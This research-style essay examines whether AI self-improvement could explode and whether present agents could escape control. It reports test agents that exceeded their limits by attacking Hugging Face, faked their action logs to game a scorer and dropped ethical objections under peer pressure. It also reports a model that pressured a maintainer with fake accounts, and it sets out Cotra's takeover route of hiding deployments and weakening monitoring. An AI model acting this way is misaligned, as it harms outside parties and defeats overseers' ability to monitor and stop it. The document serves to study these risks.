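According to Ho and Whitfill, companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on computing. Under standard economic assumptions, this suggests that doubling labour alone would raise research output by only 26 percent. The estimates of *r* then shrink to a third of their size, which puts all the central ones below 1. If researchers could not make up for missing experiments at all, extra labour would add nothing, whatever the value of *r*.

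In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting results. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not solve this problem, because it would reduce the computing needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same factor.

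It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. The transformer brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when training uses little, so researchers who ran only small tests might have underrated it. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an economic formula that falls between these extremes. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. If labour and computing have equal weight, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about ten times as fast. A different setting lowers the limit to 4-fold, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the correct setting.

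Such a bottleneck would prevent infinite growth but might still allow an intelligence explosion. At 30 times today's pace, researchers would make ten years of progress in four months. Companies also keep buying chips, so computing power would not stay fixed.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI can avoid this limit by attempting problems and learning from automatic checks. AI research offers many similar checks, such as whether a change makes training faster. Biology offers fewer, because its experiments are often slow and expensive. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research while AI remained much less capable in other fields.

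### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does 90 percent of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue that a single task that is hard to speed up could delay self-improvement. But the limit rises as people's share of the work shrinks. If AI does 99 percent instantly, research can go 100 times as fast.

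The outcome then depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, in which sufficiently fast automation could produce explosive growth despite these bottlenecks. That model automates both hardware and software research, so it does not show that better software alone would be enough for explosive growth. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

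Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests that full automation could take longer than METR's trend implies. Naam found a 33-fold gap between the two at OpenAI. If AI improved equally fast at both, the gap would delay full automation by only about a year and a half, at METR's latest doubling time. But Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that AI also improves more slowly at real work. If so, the delay grows every month, and full automation could come much later than the trend implies.

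Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a broader sceptical case. It predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it now rarely completes, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. For example, AI would be far better than people at finding a bug, but software would still face largely the same constraints. The prediction already fits mathematics poorly, since AI has solved some of the field's most famous problems. It may fit AI research better, because researchers have to wait for an experiment even when their idea is correct.

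### Limits on working in parallel

Automated researchers could far outnumber the few thousand human researchers that leading AI companies employ now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person up to a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would equal about 20 million researcher-days of work each day, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

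The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers.

Twenty million researchers would not necessarily make progress 20 million times as fast as one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. The Jones model ignores these limits, so in the model infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

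Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can make at any moment. They can do more once the software improves, but they can't skip the steps in between. This model is more realistic than one that allows unlimited parallel work, but it would be harder to fit to data. Faster researchers might help even when more researchers would not, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast can get through a chain of dependent ideas sooner, though it still has to wait for experiments.

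### The time around the loop

Developers currently spend three months or more on some training runs. A researcher may improve the training method on the first day, but the improvement does not help with further research until a better AI model is ready. In the simple model, efficiency rises continuously, without this wait.

Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. He shows that progress cannot become infinite by a given date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Each improvement adds a finite amount, so infinite progress would require infinitely many improvements before that date.

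Suppose the first trip around the feedback loop takes six months, and each later trip takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many trips then fit within a year, so even a small fixed gain on each would be enough for infinite growth. If the trips instead take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the *n*th taking 6/*n* months, their total length has no limit. Only finitely many trips are then finished by any given date, so growth never becomes infinite, however much each trip achieves.

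Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to approach zero. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Developers can avoid some long training runs by improving an existing model, and better methods can shorten the rest, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

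AI could still improve dangerously fast even if each generation took some minimum time. If each trip around the loop took one month and made AI ten times as capable by some measure, it would become a trillion times as capable in a year, though its capability would never become infinite. Ord expects less dramatic growth, in which progress accelerates as AI replaces people and shortens the loop, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. He also notes that even a one-time tenfold speedup could make research dangerously fast, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

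*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number that resembles *k* in Fermi's reactor. The number measures how much an improvement helps later research relative to how much harder that research has become. The effects of an improvement grow from one cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, those effects can at most double every six months, however many researchers a company adds.

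Companies also learn from each other. Suppose there are two identical companies, and an improvement at one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Measurements of a single company could therefore miss feedback between companies.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

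Burtsev points out that more money or computing power can speed up research that does not feed on itself, and that true feedback may at first be too weak to notice. Faster progress therefore does not prove an explosion. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. This is evidence that AI helps with research, but it does not show whether the gains would continue if spending stopped growing.

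Tom Cunningham and co-authors focus on that condition in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), defining self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI can speed up its own progress without growth in human labour or training compute. Citing their work, Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. To estimate *r* better, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, but companies don't publish enough of this information.

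Other useful measurements would test particular bottlenecks:

| Measurement | An explosion is more likely if | An explosion is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Give researchers different computing budgets at random | Those with small budgets still find major improvements | Discoveries fall in proportion to the budget |
| Test small-scale discoveries in large training runs | Most of them still work | The best methods show their value only at full scale |
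| Separate gains from better algorithms and better data | Algorithms explain most of the progress | Progress depends mainly on new data from people |
| Track the research tasks that people still do | Their share keeps shrinking quickly | A few tasks remain and hold up the rest |
| Record how long each new generation takes | The time keeps falling | The time settles at several months |

Ho and Whitfill propose the first three as experiments. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times for both initial training and later reinforcement learning. Even good data might not settle the question if *r* is close to 1, since a small error could then change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion. The experiments would also be expensive. Testing whether a discovery works in the largest training runs takes enough computing power for such a run, so few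 organisations outside the leading AI companies could do it.

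## Whether present systems could and would escape control

An intelligence explosion would make AI harder to control, but people could lose control without one. Today's agents could escape if they had the capability, propensity and opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require. The Singapore Consensus, the statement on safety research that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published that summer, does not reassess what present systems can do.

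In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public information or withdraw without public notice, so the published findings may be more favorable to them than a full account would be.

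### The quality of the experiments

Most evidence from before July 2026 comes from experiments. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, and graded each study on three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity:** the test measures the property it claims to measure.
- **Content validity:** the test covers the whole property, rather than one part of it.
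- **External validity:** the result would hold outside the experiment.

A study's evidence counted as "speculative" if it got a failing grade on any of the three, and as strong only if it got good grades on at least two. The 19 studies produced 25 assessments because some covered several properties.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments for and against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |
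| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and whether it is in a test | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Earning a reward in an unintended way | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
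| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and keeping the copies running | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but not the developer's intention | 1 for | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control as a whole to be "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, so a weak grade is no reason to think that loss of control is unlikely.

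The evidence here is hard to interpret, mostly because the test conditions were artificial. In one study, researchers put 16 models in scenarios where they could keep pursuing their goals only by doing something harmful. Many models did so, but they may have been solving the problem in front of them rather than trying to survive. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that became steadily easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, without having been trained to do so. They did this less than 1 percent of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour.

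Summerfield and colleagues (2025), whom Uuk and colleagues cite, compare research on scheming AI to the studies of ape language in the 1970s. They warn that researchers may again be seeing human-like reasoning where a simpler explanation would do. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Even with this selection, the evidence that any property is present was at most "weakly plausible".

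The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and at least one conclusion already looks out of date. The strongest study of situational awareness found that models lacked it, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were becoming more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never achieve it for the most dangerous properties, presumably because the most realistic way to test whether an AI can escape is to give it a real chance to do so. In July 2026, two organisations accidentally gave AI systems such a chance.

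### Two tests that reached the real world

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a protected program. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but on 8 July some that were stuck found a way to communicate with each other, and agents also got online. Within days they were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

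*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Agents then went further into OpenAI's own network, until a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

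The agents did all this to get a better test score. Many had already found the flag by a shortcut, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the possibility that they were looking for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flag was found, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

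The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a similar challenge on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

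### Capability

The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can organise themselves on a large scale. They divided up the work, built shared tools and agreed on signals for when to wait or stop. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

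The same agents also made basic mistakes. They got in each other's way, crashed some of their own runs, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. During the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents looked for a general method of fooling the scorer but never found one.

The agents' ability to survive is less clear than their ability to break in. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July after many runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why the runs ended, but the drop suggests that the group still depended on computing time that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its model to outside computers, which an agent would probably need to do to keep running after its developer decided to switch it off.

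OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the system mainly responsible. The incident was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because the company could recover from it. It probably was one for a time under the European Union's looser definition, because nobody at OpenAI was reliably directing those agents. It was also not quite a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing.

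### Propensity

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

That figure describes agents that had already joined an unauthorised group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent used the board. Some of those that found it refused to help, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

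Other agents gave up their objections easily. OpenAI describes an agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An agent's behaviour when tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Christiano fears that this kind of reinforcement will produce power-seeking agents.

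The agents' attempts at concealment are harder to interpret. Of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20 percent showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of it. Whenever the agents explained why, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But a false record can also mislead a human investigator, and the investigators could not rule out larger falsifications they had missed. They had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and could not run the main model themselves.

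The agents showed little sign of wanting to preserve themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing the test, because the results would help the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score, or mainly about its own survival, would not do this.

Mythos 5 often claimed that its targets were not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

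AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Correcting the model should have helped if it had simply been confused, so its claim looks more like an excuse than an error. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". However, the replays were simulations, and the model may have doubted what the researchers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were in a test, which makes it hard to know how much of this improvement would hold outside one.

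Such incidents seem rare as a share of everything agents do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. All four happened in tests from a single supplier that wrongly told the models they had no internet access. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search relied partly on Claude to judge 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth case. Less severe misbehaviour is more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

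### Opportunity

All the break-ins described here happened during security tests in which developers or testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. The British institute had also deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and activity on an earlier message board. Agents later overloaded the service they were using to talk to each other, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. Its security team repaired the service and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the incident did not know agents had been using it this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

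OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later applied the system's current version to the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

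These results suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, but a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when agents share what they learn. If the reduction had applied evenly, seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. A single agent found the login details that first gave the group access to Hugging Face accounts, and hundreds of others built on discoveries like that one.

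The speed at which agents act also makes them harder to control. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. During the incident, agents sent an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half-hour. In the long term, the company wants software to shut down such activity automatically.

Testing is also risky because developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. They often test their strongest models before anyone else can use them, so the most capable agents may have their best opportunities to escape before release, when outsiders cannot see them.

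### Four readings of the attack

Most commentators accept the main facts about the Hugging Face attack but disagree about what it shows. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus see a failure of company oversight. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the hacking was task-driven and that people have misdescribed it as rebellion. The attack also resembles what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", in which small faults in a complicated system combine in a way nobody foresaw.

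| Reading | What we should expect next |
|---|---|
| Warning shot | Stronger agents cause worse incidents unless safeguards improve faster than the agents do |
| Normal accident | Careful organisations also have incidents, each with a different combination of causes |
| Failure of oversight | Incidents become rare wherever companies isolate and monitor their agents properly |
| Task-driven hacking | Agents break rules when doing so seems to help with a task, and seldom otherwise |

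Newport's reading describes the agents' motive well, since they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking freedom. However, a later investigation found that agents knew the attack was out of scope. An early version of this account, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, therefore went too far in saying that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

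A harmless motive is also only partly reassuring. MIRI argued that persistent systems would treat restrictions as obstacles, as these agents did, not that AI would rebel out of resentment. OpenAI adds that some of the agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. If agents learn to value these resources for almost any task, their behaviour won't be much easier to contain just because it is task-driven.

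Khlaaf and Marcus's reading best explains why the attack lasted so long. OpenAI admits that it did not act on early signs and left its monitors off. But poor oversight does not explain why the agents attacked, and OpenAI lists misalignment as a separate cause. The oversight failures also went beyond one company. A government institute that specialises in AI safety had a serious incident in the same month, and a supplier's faulty tests exposed outside systems to Anthropic's models. This pattern fits a normal accident somewhat better, though it could also mean that the whole field had low standards.

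Whether the attack works as a warning depends on the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, moved staff to safety work and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected indifference, so this is a stronger response than they predicted, although the company released its more capable Astra models within months. Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since described how an incident like this could lead to a takeover.

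Future incidents could help decide between these readings. If agents attack outside systems despite full monitoring and isolation, poor oversight will no longer be enough to explain the attacks. If they keep gathering access after finishing a task, Newport's account will look too narrow. A few years without a serious incident, while agents became much more capable, would count against the warning-shot reading.

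### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most direct recent assessment of whether a leading company's models could cause a catastrophe. The company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and partly because severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have escaped detection. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

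METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

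Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its claims against the company's data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Developers who argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited have to make that case again for each stronger model. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR's verdict applies to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. By December, OpenAI's agents could reliably break into the British institute's hardest simulated network.

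## What lies between a rogue agent and irreversible loss

An AI agent that can break into a network is still a long way from escaping human control for good. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of rogue behaviour. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments. Sourbut thinks full escape and infiltration of an organisation from the inside are still hypothetical but perhaps near. OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping the tests and locking away the main model, and a loss becomes irreversible only when responses like that no longer work.

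### When switching off stops working

People can usually stop an agent by ending its program, removing its access or, as a last resort, cutting the power. To survive all of these, a group of rogue agents would first need persistence, the ability to keep running after people discover the group and try to remove it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Patel cites Hugging Face's report that the attackers' programs restarted themselves across 11 machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. But those programs were only the attackers' tools, and the models directing them apparently still ran on OpenAI's computers.

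The group would also need resources that its owner could not take away, above all computing power. Current agents are not very good at getting money. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, describes a Claude model that needed an account during a security test, tried and failed to raise the money for it, and then found another way to register.

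Influence over later models matters because AI goes out of date within months. A rogue group that still ran on last year's model would face defenders with much better AI, unless it could recruit the new models too.

Finally, computers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, which people supply. A rogue AI would have to control enough machines or armed force to secure these for itself, or make people depend on it so heavily that they would not dare cut it off.

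An AI could cause a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense without meeting that last condition, if recovery did enough harm. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against it. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI's computers would also disable many others, and an internet shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and the defenders. If those were the only options left, recovery would be ruinous even if the AI had no robots or soldiers.

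### Cotra's route through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra's account from August 2026 starts inside an AI company, where rogue agents would have computing power and new models close at hand. It has four stages:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment inside the company and keep it hidden.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that could expose them, and draw newer, more capable models into the group.
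3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controls the company and the development of future models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, so the group can seize hard power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first stage within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She gives no date for a takeover and says she is very unsure when AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. On the podcast, she added that a lasting rogue deployment might already be possible, depending largely on the company's security.

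She also wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her estimate of how far the attack went from ordinary cheating towards a takeover, not a probability or a date. Her starting point is the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent would typically edit a test or look up the answers. The July attack involved far more agents, closer cooperation, longer and more ambitious plans, and more deception.

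The figure is an impression, since nobody has a unit for that distance. It also mainly describes what agents are inclined to do. Cotra expects another jump of the same size to give agents a strong motive to maintain a hidden deployment, which would bring them to the start of her pathway. The later stages also require opportunities that stronger motives alone can't create.

### Staying hidden

To set up a rogue deployment, agents must be able to start other agents without anyone noticing. The agents Cotra studied could not do this, because OpenAI had given each one a fixed budget and no permission to launch more. Later agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster, which might have let them do so, but that activity set off the alarm on 19 July, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

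Each new resource a rogue group takes gives people another chance to notice it, which supports the objection that they would discover the group before it became powerful. Companies can also monitor agents more closely than they have. IST found that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the incidents it examined.

Cotra replies that the July agents were careless about people because they expected an automated scorer to check their work. They got most of their ideas from a research paper that described such a scorer. She thinks they would have made equally elaborate plans to fool people if the paper had described human reviewers. The same models give relationship advice as chatbots, so they know a good deal about how people think.

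She imagines a hidden group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents. Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 agents, so 100 more would add about 0.3 percent and could easily escape notice, while 10,000 more would add a third. A smaller group might therefore be easier to hide but less able to do anything important.

A company could still look in the wrong place if the AI it uses to investigate misleads it. Cotra and her fellow investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the July transcripts, and she says they had no protection against that model misleading them. A rogue group of agents might interfere with the AI that investigators use, and staff might not become suspicious because they are used to AI making careless mistakes. Nobody has caught agents doing this to an investigation, but the possibility is a good reason to keep some records that AI cannot alter and to have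 people check them.

### Passing an aim to later models

To sustain a takeover through several generations of AI, agents would need a goal that lasts as long. IST concludes that the agents in the recent incidents were focused on their immediate tasks rather than a broader goal. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no obvious reason to act for the group's future.

The agents' cooperation also had limits. One agent had started a project in which agents risked their own results to learn about the scorer. When its turn came to run a riskier version, it calculated that it had little to gain and backed out. Cotra says agents generally accepted a loss only if the benefit to the others was large.

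However, a group's work can outlast its members. Citing OpenAI's report, Cotra says that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found the earlier group's messages and built on them. They replaced the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, which the earlier group had tried and failed to do. No agent from the earlier group had to survive for this to happen, and the second model needed no special training to continue the work.

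Cotra thinks a lasting aim could develop in a similar way. Agents given an impossible task might create a hidden group to help them cheat. If that group found it useful to survive and recruit new models, it could continue long after the test. Patel adds that copies of one model tend to react alike, so if one copy joins a conspiracy, most of the others might too.

But that resemblance is weaker between models with different training. The new model in July also faced the same kind of test, so it had its own reason to use the earlier work. That doesn't show it would have adopted an aim it had no use for. Rogue agents might instead tamper with the next model's training, as in Pistillo and colleagues' misalignment cycle, but the tampering would have to last. This part of the pathway has the least evidence.

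Patel suggests that independently trained models would be more likely to report a conspiracy, which he sees as an argument for open-source AI. Cotra doubts that open models could keep the strongest systems in check, because open models will be much less capable. A rival company's best model would be a stronger check, if competitors were willing to inspect each other's work.

### From a company to hard power

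If rogue agents gained control of a leading AI company, they would have enormous resources. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028. But outsiders could still stop the company's payments, cut its electricity or send in the police. The agents could prevent this only by keeping their control secret or by having power outside the company.

The physical world may slow a rogue agent down. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Patel himself thinks robots might not be in wide use until the 2030s or 2040s. Until then, AI would need people to run power stations and repair computers, so it could kill a great many people and still depend on the survivors.

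Some dangers spread faster than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues note that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. This asymmetry makes a catastrophe easier to cause, but causing one is not the same as gaining lasting control.

Cotra's pathway avoids much of the delay because the AI would not have to build an army. She expects countries to have already adopted AI strategists and drones to keep up with their rivals. The pace then depends less on factories than on how much authority governments give AI. The distinction between capability and power is most useful here because a government can buy excellent AI and still refuse to let it command weapons.

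### Defenders with AI of their own

Rogue agents would also meet resistance from people who have AI. Hugging Face detected its intruders largely through AI-based defences. In the British test, the software project's human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, since AI can speed up both.

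Other organisations might not do as well as Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours says nobody knows what a similar swarm would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. IST says Hugging Face was an unusual target because an AI company that already uses AI for defence is better placed to detect such an attack.

Governments would also have to know who was attacking them. In an exercise run by the research organisation RAND, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack. If officials wrongly blamed a rival state, the agents would gain time, and two governments that ought to cooperate might end up in conflict.

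*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from superintelligence. The essay notes that such protection would also work against a person or company using obedient AI to seize power, which makes it worthwhile even to people who doubt that AI will rebel. Getting AI that the defenders can trust is a harder problem. In Cotra's scenario, the best models belong to the rogue group, so a government that bought its defences from the same company might be relying on the attacker.

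### Multiplying the steps

A takeover of this kind needs many things to go wrong, which could make it very unlikely. The table gives invented probabilities from two people. Each figure is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried observer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a rogue deployment | 50% | 90% |
| It stays hidden until it can reach later models | 20% | 70% |
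| Later models join and keep its aims | 20% | 70% |
| The group gains control of the company | 20% | 70% |
| It gains hard power that people cannot take back | 10% | 60% |
| **All five** | **0.04%** | **19%** |

The sceptic's overall estimate is one in 2,500, and the worried observer's is nearly one in five. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of six at any step, but these differences multiply to a factor of more than 450. Two people can therefore agree that every step is possible and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

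Estimating each step separately, as if the steps were independent, can understate the overall risk. Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies have weak security and very capable agents. Each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 3 percent. But the chance of all five happening is about 30 percent, because weak security and capable agents make every step more likely.

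Treating these chances as independent can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose a rogue group has a 50 percent chance of gaining a lot of computing power and a 50 percent chance of staying hidden. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent. But if only one in ten groups that gain that much computing power stays hidden, the chance of both is 5 percent. The events of 19 July fit this pattern, since the agents exposed themselves by gaining more access.

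A single chain also leaves out repeated attempts and other routes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because developers can fix a weakness after the first failure, but only if they notice the failure. IST reports that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same barrier as the July agents and given up, so the barrier seemed to work until more persistent models arrived.

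### Smith's doubt about the intelligence explosion

The economics blogger Noah Smith is increasingly sceptical that the debate about AI safety is focused on the right event. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

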